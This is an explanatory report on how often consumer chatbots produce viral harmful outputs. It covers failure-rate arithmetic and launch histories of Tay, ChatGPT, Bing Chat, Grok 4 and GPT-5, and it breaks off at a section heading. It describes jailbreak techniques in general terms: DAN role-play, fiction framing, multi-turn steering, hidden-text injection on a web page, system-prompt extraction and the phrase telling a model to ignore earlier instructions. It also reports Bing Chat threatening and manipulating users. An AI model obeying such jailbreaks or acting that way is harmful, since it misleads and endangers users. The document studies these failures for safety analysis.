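# How often consumer AI products produce viral harmful outputs, and what that says about their safety teams

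## What counts as a viral harmful output, and what its rate is measured against

A consumer AI product is a chatbot or image generator that the public can use without technical skill, usually through a website or phone app. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. These products will write or draw most of what users request, and some of their outputs are harmful. A harmful output is a reply or image that breaks the product's own content policy or that outsiders reasonably judge harmful, such as instructions for a crime, a sexual image of a real person, abuse of an ethnic group, or encouragement of someone's suicidal thoughts. Most harmful outputs reach only one user. A viral harmful output is one that spreads widely on social media or that major news outlets report.

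People tend to take a viral failure as a sign that the company's safety team, the staff who build and test the product's protections, did poor work. To tell whether they are right, we need to know how often viral failures happen to companies in general, and that rate depends on what we count and what we divide the count by.

### How companies hold back harmful outputs

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Plenty of that text is vile or dangerous, and the model can produce more like it. So companies add filters, which here means everything they use to stop harmful outputs.

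Companies control harmful outputs largely through training, in which they give the model hazardous requests and reward it for declining them or answering safely. They also use classifiers, separate programs that sort text or images into acceptable and unacceptable. BlueDot Impact's *Input/output filtering* describes the usual arrangement, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply before the user sees it. Companies can also change the system prompt, hidden instructions placed before whatever the user types. This requires no retraining, so it suits quick repairs, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists such changes among the company's remedies for harmful outputs that its monitoring finds. The bluntest option is to block a feature, such as editing photographs of real people. No technique for controlling outputs is perfect, according to CSET's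 *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University, and developers often combine several.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows how the layers fit together in an image generator. (A system card is the safety document a company publishes alongside a model.) A language model first refuses requests that conflict with the company's policy. A second model, the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded pictures in the remaining requests and can block them. The monitor also checks any picture the generator produces before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images, so the results don't measure how often ordinary requests produce them. With one of the product's two models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden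 image. With the other model, that last figure was 1.41%.

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that someone writes to get a harmful output past the filters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it almost the same way, as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on outputs. Many jailbreaks disguise the forbidden request by putting it in a story or role-play, or by encoding it. They require no programming. Less than a week after ChatGPT's public release, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) described the fun of asking it for crimes to commit and then looking for a way past its refusal.

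A jailbreak that works on the model may still fail in the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers used in ChatGPT, so those scores measure only the model's own resistance to jailbreaks.

### Four events that people confuse

A policy violation is an output that breaks the company's written rules, whether or not anyone notices or minds. The number of violations depends on whose rules apply and who grades. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, compares several published tests. HarmBench has a strict criterion for a successful attack, while policy-based schemes often count a reply as unsafe once it gives usable help, even under a disclaimer, so the same reply can pass one test and fail another. OpenAI had a simpler version of this problem when a model scored only 0.868 for handling hateful content. The company's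 *GPT-5.5* system card attributes the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Expert graders also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who graded replies to distressed users agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

A harmful output is an elicited failure if a user worked to obtain it, typically with a jailbreak, and an unelicited failure if an ordinary request produced it. *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reports examples of both. Users got bomb-making instructions from chatbots by presenting the request as fiction. An ordinary search for Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher who was organising a public test of chatbots, led an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce a profile that speculated about her shoe-buying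 and made sexist remarks about her looks.

The closest published measurement of the difference comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs standard tests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous prompts to eight openly downloadable models, first in plain form and then under eleven kinds of jailbreak. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models did better under attack, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Even the plain prompts asked for something hazardous, so the 11% is not a rate of unelicited failure in everyday use. Such requests fall between the two categories, because the user wanted the harmful output but did no work to get it. They are also the easiest to catch, so a filter that misses one looks worse than a filter that an elaborate jailbreak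 defeats.

A failure goes viral because of its audience, which may care little about the company's rules or the user's effort. In 2023, hobbyists were posting funny or disturbing outputs on social media, and Chowdhury told O'Brien that whether a fix followed depended on how egregious the output was and how influential the person who found it was. Bing's profile of her became a viral failure, by the definition above, when the Associated Press reported it, though it is unclear whether the profile broke any written Microsoft rule. Conversely, a company's logs can hold thousands of policy violations that no outsider ever sees. A screenshot of the final reply seldom shows how much work went into getting it, so readers may mistake an elicited failure for an unelicited one.

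### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event happens in a class of similar cases, called a reference class. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. Choosing the class is the hard part, because every case belongs to many classes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that the probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and argues that this is a problem for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency.

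Suppose 10 of 40 launches produced a viral failure in the launch period, the first 30 days after a product or major new feature opens to the general public. The base rate is 25%. If 8 of the 40 launches were image generators, and 4 of those had a viral failure, the base rate for a new image generator is 50%. If its maker has launched three products before, all without a viral failure, the base rate from the company's own record is 0%.

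All three sums are correct. The narrower classes resemble the new product more closely but contain very few cases. A company with a 25% risk at every launch would have three clean launches in a row about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so three clean launches are weak evidence that a company does better than average.

### One week of use, four rates

A rate also needs an exposure, the amount of use in which we count failures. For AI products, this may be the number of replies, conversations, users or launches.

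Suppose a chatbot attracts 1 million users in its first week. Each user has 5 conversations with 10 replies each, which makes 5 million conversations and 50 million replies. Of those replies, 5,000 are harmful, and one of the harmful replies ends up in the newspapers. The 5,000 harmful replies occur in only 2,000 conversations, held by 1,000 users, because someone who has found a weakness tends to use it again.

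| Exposure | Calculation | Rate | Question it comes closest to answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,000 of 50 million | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | How good is the filter? |
| Conversations | 2,000 of 5 million | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 | How likely is one conversation to go wrong for the user? |
| Users | 1,000 of 1 million | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | What risk does a user run in a week? |
| Launches | 1 of 1 | 100% for this launch; 25% in the record of 40 | How likely is the company to get bad press? |

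The company could honestly report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 replies while a critic honestly reported 1 in 1,000 users. A reader can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how the harmful replies are distributed among users. Each user receives 50 replies, so if harmful replies occurred at random, nearly 5,000 users, or 0.5%, would get at least one, which is five times the true rate per user.

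Published rates also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures count what users wrote rather than harmful replies, but the choice of denominator affects both kinds of rate in the same way. OpenAI's two suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, can't be compared with each other in this way because the first covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

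A rate's denominator can easily change when the rate is reported second-hand. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on those estimates, changed the 0.15% of users to 0.15% of conversations, then multiplied it by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did the same multiplication but kept the original unit, giving 1.2 million people. Each of those people had at least one such conversation, so there were at least 1.2 million conversations.

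Even the right denominator may need to be split between users who try to get harmful outputs and those who don't. Suppose that 20,000 of the million users in the invented week were trying, and that 600 of them succeeded. The other 400 affected users had done nothing unusual. An ordinary user's risk is then 400 in 980,000, or 1 in 2,450, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all users. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use the chatbot wants the figure for ordinary users, unless the teenager is likely to try to get harmful outputs.

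The rate per reply is a good measure of the filter's quality only while the mix of prompts stays the same. If the 20,000 people made 20 attempts each, they sent 400,000 hostile prompts. If 4,000 of the harmful replies came from those prompts, the filter failed on 1% of attempts, a hundred times the rate across all replies. If the same people lost interest the following week, the rate per reply would fall sharply even though the filter hadn't changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports failures per 100,000 replies in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. For this reason, figures like these are not comparable with a failure rate on prompts that testers wrote to cause failures.

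Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The invented chatbot's replies are harmful at that same rate. An automated grader that caught 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about 4,750 real failures and about 50,000 false ones. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate about eleven times the true one.

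A company's chance of bad press depends on the total number of harmful outputs and on whether one of them spreads, so the rates per reply, conversation and user don't measure it. Suppose the chatbot grows to 4 million users while a better filter halves the rate per reply. Each user sees half as many harmful replies, but the weekly total doubles to 10,000, so journalists have twice as many to find. The rate per launch does address bad press, but for a single launch it can only be 0% or 100%, so it has to be estimated from a reference class of other launches. It also counts a product with 100 million users and one with 10,000 as one launch each, so a company's clean record may reflect a good filter or a small number of users.

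## Public launches that became jailbreaking contests

The launches of Microsoft's Tay in 2016, OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 turned into open contests to make the chatbots misbehave. Users of all three were sharing embarrassing outputs within about a day. Such contests have since become routine at launches, and AI testing companies now do much of what hobbyists used to do.

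### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the language of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone with a Twitter account could tweet at it, and it replied in tweets, so any harmful reply was immediately public.

A few hours after the release, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and encouraged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the trolls coordinated their effort and heavily used a function that had Tay repeat whatever a user typed. Using the repeat function barely counts as a jailbreak, since the user writes the harmful text that the bot publishes.

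Tay also posted offensive tweets when users weren't trying to provoke them. In one example from the same article, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's reply brought in Hitler. The article attributes such replies to Tay learning from its conversations. If that is right, the trolls who provoked Tay also caused it to send offensive replies to other people.

Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours of its launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 tweets a minute, too many for a few people to check before they went out.

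Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. He said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not describe the tests or name the vulnerability, so his account is hard to check. He did say that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is a different aim from finding out how an attacker could abuse it. A tester whose job was to embarrass Microsoft would probably have tried the repeat function early on.

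Microsoft had some reason for confidence. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that young people turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and often told it that they loved it. People who want comfort from a chatbot have little reason to make it praise Hitler, and a vile reply in a private chat has no audience. So XiaoIce's record, even with 40 million users, was poor evidence of how a chatbot would fare with a hostile crowd on Twitter. XiaoIce ran into trouble too in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent took it off the messaging service QQ after the chatbot told users that its "China dream" was to go to America.

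### ChatGPT

Meta's BlenderBot 3 drew some bad press in August 2022, but ChatGPT's was the next launch to become a mass jailbreaking contest. OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and more than a million people signed up in five days. Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, took that figure from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could trace it only to a tweet by the chief executive, Sam Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the figure, but warned that Altman had an incentive to promote the product.

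OpenAI had expected far fewer users. Willison (2023) quotes a report that the highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. Many employees not directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened.

People got past ChatGPT's refusals on the first day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered their methods from Twitter in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Most of them wrapped the request in a story, a poem or an acting role, while others claimed to be testing the model or insisted politely. The results included instructions for hot-wiring a car. Some attempts failed, and Mowshowitz already saw signs that OpenAI was adding safeguards. He thought this approach was futile because somebody will find a prompt that unlocks any capability a model has. Willison had the same intuition four days after the launch, though he credited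 OpenAI with making it a challenge to get ChatGPT to suggest crimes.

OpenAI had tested ChatGPT before release. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, told him that everybody at OpenAI had sat down and tried to break the model, that outside groups had done the same, and that trusted users had been given early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team had found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds also produced by GPT-3.5, the family of models underneath ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was already in use and OpenAI considered it safe enough, so the team did not treat ChatGPT as a completely new risk.

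That reasoning misjudged the launch, although it was sound about the model. Leike said the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year, and his colleague John Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities were not substantially different. The difference was that anybody could now use the model for free in a chat window. This is about as close as these products have come to a natural experiment, because the model stayed roughly the same while the number of people probing it rose enormously. It isn't a clean one, since OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, which may have made it easier to lead astray.

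OpenAI had also warned people in its ChatGPT launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its separate classifier for unsafe content would miss some of it (OpenAI, 2022). It asked users to report problems and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. The company was especially interested in harmful outputs that could occur without an attack, but much of what it got was jailbreaks, according to Agarwal.

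The most famous of these was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character without rules that users told ChatGPT to play. Its inventor was a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a Reddit post in December 2022. Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Others changed the wording until it worked again, and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, which added an imaginary penalty for refusing, appeared on 4 February 2023 and went viral. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates two more versions to 7 February. By then OpenAI seemed to have responded again, and when Vice's reporter tried DAN, it declined to say the worst word it knew.

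OpenAI would not comment on DAN to either publication, so the evidence that it was patching particular prompts comes mostly from users who found that those prompts had stopped working. Some of these failures may have been chance, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, as OpenAI had pointed out in the launch post. A prompt that works half the time will look broken to half the people who try it once. But OpenAI probably was patching jailbreaks while users wrote new ones to get around the patches. Mira Murati, the company's technology chief, had told The Washington Post in December that it was updating the model weekly, and Agarwal told Heaven that the team added jailbreaks to its training and testing data.

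The jailbreakers had various motives. Walker wanted to find the limits and show that they weren't very strict. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases" and wanted to expose them, and that he was helping programmers by revealing its failures. Some conservatives tried to make the chatbot use a racial slur, to show that its rules were absurd. Schulman admitted to Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics. OpenAI conceded in February, in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, that many of the complaints about biased or offensive outputs were valid and had uncovered real limitations.

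### Bing Chat

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, the same day as those last two versions of DAN. The chatbot used a newer OpenAI model, and Microsoft let people in gradually from a waiting list.

The first leak came a day later, according to Every's *Bada Bing* (2023). Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old company founder, got the chatbot to disclose its system prompt, including its internal code name, Sydney, and an instruction to keep its rules confidential. The leak embarrassed Microsoft but hurt nobody. The hostile replies that made Bing notorious began to circulate over the following week. *Bing Unbound* describes one user who had tweeted about trying to extract the prompt. The chatbot told him that it could expose his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job.

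In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose admitted he had been trying to push the system out of its comfort zone, as Fortune (2023) reported. Other users did much less to provoke it. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, described a user who asked when a film was showing and got an argument about what year it was, followed by a scolding. Bing's record therefore includes both elicited and unelicited failures, and some that fall in between, because a long, personal conversation is an unusual use of a search engine but hardly an attack.

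Microsoft's explanation focused on the length of the conversations. *The new Bing & Edge*, its report on the first seven days, says that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes imitated the user's tone. It wrote that most users would not run into the imitation problem because it took a lot of prompting. The report doesn't give the number of users, only that testers came from more than 169 countries and had given 71% of the AI-written answers a thumbs-up.

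About two days later, on 17 February, Microsoft limited everybody to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. It justified the limits by saying that most people found their answer within 5 exchanges and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. That 1% is less reassuring than Microsoft made it sound, because even if it counted messages from both sides, those chats had about 25 or more questions, and Microsoft had seen trouble at 15. So at least about 1% of chats reached 15 questions, which is a lot of chats in a product with testers in 169 countries.

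Neither post describes any testing before the preview. Microsoft presented the preview as the test, and wrote that it could not do this work "solely in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal. This is a little surprising, because Microsoft had also made XiaoIce, whose users had been confiding in it for years. But XiaoIce was built for companionship and Bing for search, and the first-week report lists "social entertainment" among the uses Microsoft hadn't fully foreseen.

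The limits kept all users, including those who had never had a problem, out of the conditions in which the model produced bad responses, but left the model itself unchanged. The Verge reported that by 21 February Microsoft was already loosening the limits and preparing a setting that would let users choose the chatbot's tone.

Bing could read web pages, which ChatGPT at the time could not, so attackers could also manipulate it through text they put online. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, added false details about himself to his own page in white text that a casual visitor would not see. A day or two later he got Bing to repeat one of them. As with Tay, one person's tampering could change the answers other users received.

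### From hobbyists to organised contests

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) includes Riedl's experiment and describes jailbreaking as a hobby in April 2023. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could post prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. His jailbreaking newsletter had several thousand followers. He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Researchers later collected more than a thousand jailbreak prompts from such sites and forums.

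The company can also see the prompts on a public list, and they may stop working. One of the site's role-play prompts worked on the original ChatGPT, but Metz found that it worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Riedl expected "sort of a race", with users finding new jailbreaks as old ones stopped working.

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a red-teaming contest with the support of the White House. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, called it the first public red teaming of its kind. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models. According to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), each participant had 50 minutes at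 a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to invent a landmark or to call one group of people less valuable than another. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

The companies wanted a large and varied group of testers. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that a company could not do red teaming at scale internally. The participants included security researchers, 220 community college students and an 11-year-old who was proud of having broken "probably seven AI".

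According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and graders accepted 2,702 as successes. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but those counts make it 42.3%. Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so neither figure measures the chance that an attempt works. Across all conversations, the success rate was about 15%. Skill mattered a good deal, as the three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%.

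Success depended heavily on the task, as ITPro Today reported from the organisers' later analysis:

| Task | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 76% |
| Invent a place | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a law | 45% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

The tasks at the top of the table would rarely make a headline, and participants also spent more time on them. The slides record 1,668 conversations about arithmetic and 529 about human rights. An overall success rate from this contest is therefore weak evidence about the outputs that make a launch go wrong in public.

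Old tricks did badly, and one familiar prompt, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted role-play tricks already in circulation, but the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and story-writing among the strategies that worked. Both can be true if the companies had trained their models to resist well-known role-play scripts but not the general technique. CyberScoop met a doctoral student who got a model to praise the Holocaust by inventing a musical for it to write.

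The most reliable method was simply to ask a question that contained a false claim, which the chatbot then went along with. Iyengar (2024), in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*, gives the example of a user who asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and got an explanation of Qatar's large ore reserves. People often ask such questions by accident, and the organisers concluded that innocent users may steer a model in the same ways as hackers. This makes it harder to separate elicited from unelicited failures.

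The contest's results could not be used to rank the companies, because the organisers hid which model was which and the models had different levels of protection. Some had extra layers of filters, and at least one had few or no safeguards. The judges also disagreed about what counted as a failure. When a participant got a model to rate doctors above other professions, some judges saw a failure and others saw an ordinary remark about the value of medicine.

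Later contests required more than a single bad reply. At DEF CON in August 2024, participants attacked OLMo, an open model. *To Err is AI* (2024) says a panel paid cash to participants who demonstrated a flaw that the model's public documentation should disclose. The security company Gray Swan then ran a contest with $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute was its main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed.

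### Grok 4 and GPT-5

By 2025 security companies were competing to publish the first jailbreak of each new model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later NeuralTrust, which sells protection for AI systems, reported that it had jailbroken the model by leading it towards forbidden subjects over several messages, without asking for them outright. It reported success rates of 67% for instructions for an incendiary weapon, 50% for an illegal drug and 30% for a toxin. xAI did not publish a system card with the launch, so outsiders could not compare these results with xAI's own tests.

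OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red teaming. Within a day, the security company NeuralTrust reported a jailbreak that worked by steering a story over several messages. Another security company, SPLX, ran its own attacks and judged the model almost unusable for businesses out of the box. SPLX based that judgment on tests without a system prompt, but ChatGPT runs GPT-5 with one.

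These companies were selling services to make AI models safe, so a report that a famous new model was unsafe, published while everyone was talking about it, was excellent advertising. They choose the targets and the attacks, and they have no reason to publicise a launch where their attacks failed. Their percentages measure how well their best methods worked on the requests they chose, not how often a model fails in everyday use. The jailbreaks can still be genuine. OpenAI's own staff had admitted in 2023 that it was easy to write prompts that got past ChatGPT's refusals, so a commercial tester's success two years later is not very surprising.

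Such reports are also doubtful examples of viral failures, since they circulated mainly in the security trade press and most users of Grok or ChatGPT probably never heard of them.

### What the launches share and where they differ

| Launch | First widely shared failure or published jailbreak | Who found it | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Within 16 hours | Trolls, many from 4chan | User studies and stress tests |
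| ChatGPT | Same day | Twitter users | Red teaming by staff and outsiders; early access |
| Bing Chat | 1 day (system prompt); under 7 days (threats) | Users from the waiting list | Not described in Microsoft's posts |
| Grok 4 | 2 days | A security company | No system card at launch |
| GPT-5 | Within a day | Security companies | About 5,000 hours of red teaming |

The time to the first failure hardly varies, although the amount of testing beforehand varied a lot. GPT-5 had five thousand hours of red teaming and lasted no longer than ChatGPT had. The filters could have improved without lengthening that time, because it depends on the fastest successful attacker, and the attackers had been improving too. In 2022 people with no special training got past ChatGPT's refusals with a few lines of fiction, while the reports on GPT-5 came from professionals who built up their attacks over several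 messages.

The failures differed in who encountered them and how. Tay was designed to post publicly, so its failures reached people who had not asked for them. ChatGPT's were mostly seen first by the user who had worked to get them, and the public saw them only because that user posted a screenshot. Bing's were the most disturbing for ordinary users, since the chatbot could become hostile to someone who had come to look up a film. Bing Chat had not yet opened to the general public, so a strict count of launch-period failures would leave out one of the most famous cases.

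The companies' attitude changed as well. Lee was "deeply sorry" in 2016, but in 2023 Microsoft thanked the people who were testing Bing's limits and writing about it. Brockman, in a tweet that Metz quotes, called "democratized red teaming" one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing its models. Users do find things that a company's testers miss, but inviting the public to attack a product is also convenient for the company, which can then describe almost any jailbreak as feedback. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company had known about a weakness and accepted it or had overlooked it.

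## How a small failure rate becomes an expected number of failures

Outsiders jailbroke GPT-5 within a day despite heavy testing before release, largely because so many people were trying. Even a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts will let through about 2,000 if the public makes 2 million.

### The formula

Some users probe a product, meaning that they try to get harmful outputs from it. Five numbers give a rough estimate of how many viral failures they will cause:

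Expected viral failures = users × share who probe × attempts each × failure chance per attempt × chance that a failure spreads

In an invented example, a chatbot attracts 1 million users, and 10% of them probe it. At 20 attempts each, those 100,000 people make 2 million attempts. The filter fails on 0.1% of attempts, which gives 2,000 harmful outputs. If 1 in 1,000 of those outputs goes viral, the expected number of viral failures is 2.

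That number is an average, so if the company could repeat the launch many times, some launches would have no viral failures and others would have four or five. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending in a viral failure, so the chance that all 2 million attempts pass without one is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 2 million times. That is almost exactly e^(−2), or 14%, where e is about 2.718, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one viral failure. For other launches, the chance of at least one is approximately 1 − e^(−expected number).

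| Invented launch | Expected viral failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | 2 | 86% |
| Same users, filter twice as good | 1 | 63% |
| Same users, filter ten times as good | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 million users, filter ten times as good | 2 | 86% |
| 100 million users, original filter | 200 | Almost 100% |
| 100 million users, filter ten times as good | 20 | Almost 100% |

A product with ten times as many users needs a filter ten times as good to keep the expected number of failures the same. For the product with 100 million users, a filter ten times as good cuts the expected number of viral failures from 200 to 20, but the chance of at least one barely changes. Reducing that chance to 18% would require a filter a thousand times as good as the original.

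The formula covers only people who probe, but failures among ordinary users can be estimated in a similar way. If the other 900,000 users in the first launch get 50 replies each, and 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, they receive 450 harmful replies. If these are as likely to spread as the replies found by probing, they add 0.45 expected viral failures and raise the chance of at least one from 86% to 91%.

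The formula is better for seeing which changes matter than for predicting a particular launch. A company knows roughly how many users it has, but the other four inputs are mostly guesses. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true expected number of viral failures in the first launch could be anywhere from 0.02 to 162, so the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 2% to nearly 100%.

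### When one weakness causes most of the failures

The 86% figure also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent, so that one user's success is unrelated to the next user's chances. In practice they aren't independent, because users copy each other's prompts, as they did with DAN, and a single weakness in a filter can let through thousands of attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also multiplies a failure rate by a number of queries to estimate incidents, but describes this as a first-order approximation that does not model correlated or adversarial behaviour.

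If the average failure rate stays the same, correlation between failures doesn't change the expected number, but it can greatly reduce the chance of having any. Suppose one launch in five has a serious weakness that leads to 10 viral failures on average, and the other four launches have no viral failures. The average is still 2 per launch, but the chance that a launch has at least one is now about 20%.

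Copying also raises the average. Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak that works half the time, and people use it for 1% of the 2 million attempts. Those 20,000 attempts produce 10,000 harmful outputs, about five times as many as all the other attempts. They probably won't produce five times as many viral failures, because repeated screenshots of the same trick aren't news. The number of different weaknesses people find may therefore affect bad press more than how often they use each one. The chance of failure per attempt isn't constant either, since people tend to find better prompts as they make more attempts.

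### Published rates

Companies sometimes publish a failure rate for a consumer product. The figures are usually small, and they count very different things.

| Product | Published rate | What counts as a failure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | 0.11% | Reply that a user flagged as inappropriate | Bot messages |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | 1.1% | Reply that paid readers judged inappropriate | Bot messages |
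| My AI, six weeks after launch in 2023 | 0.01% | Reply with "non-conforming" language | Replies |
| My AI, 19 April 2023 | 0.5% (published as 99.5% conforming) | Reply that breaks Snapchat's guidelines | Replies |
| Google AI Overviews, May 2024 | Under 1 in 7 million | Violation of Google's content policy | Unique queries |
| Claude, December 2025 | 1 in 1,300 | Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | Conversations |

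All but the last are out of date and describe models far weaker than today's. They are still useful because they show how a company can honestly publish a misleading rate.

### BlenderBot 3 and the failures that users don't report

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to American adults on 5 August 2022. Users had to agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose. The 0.11% figure comes from an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) written three days after the launch, while the launch-day text gives 0.16%. The update draws on 260,000 messages and feedback from a quarter of participants, so a rate of 0.11% means about 290 flagged replies.

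Users seem to have flagged only a small part of the bot's inappropriate messages. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had flagged 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate. Paid crowdworkers read a sample and judged 1.1% inappropriate, eleven times the rate users had flagged. The crowdworkers rated 46% of the messages with an "inappropriate" flag as good, so the flags weren't very accurate either.

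The researchers then used a classifier to separate hostile conversations, in which people attacked the bot or sent it toxic messages, from ordinary ones. They classed around 30% of participants and 26% of conversations as hostile. The dividing line was fairly arbitrary, as they admit, but crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies inappropriate in hostile conversations and only 0.59% in ordinary ones.

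Yet users flagged replies at almost the same rate in both groups, 0.104% and 0.099%. Someone who has worked to make a chatbot say something vile is unlikely to flag the reply, so user reports are an especially bad measure of elicited failures.

Like any rate per reply, the 1.1% depends on the mix of users, because the bot fails more often in hostile conversations than in ordinary ones. Hostile conversations supplied 29% of the bot's messages. If they had supplied 1%, the same bot's overall rate would have been 0.61%.

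Incomplete detection can also make a forecast much too low. If 1 in 1,000 harmful replies spreads, as in the invented example, 290 harmful replies give a 25% chance of at least one viral failure. But if the true rate was closer to the crowdworkers' 1.1%, the same 260,000 messages contained about 2,900 harmful replies, and the chance was 94%.

### My AI, AI Overviews and the choice of what to count

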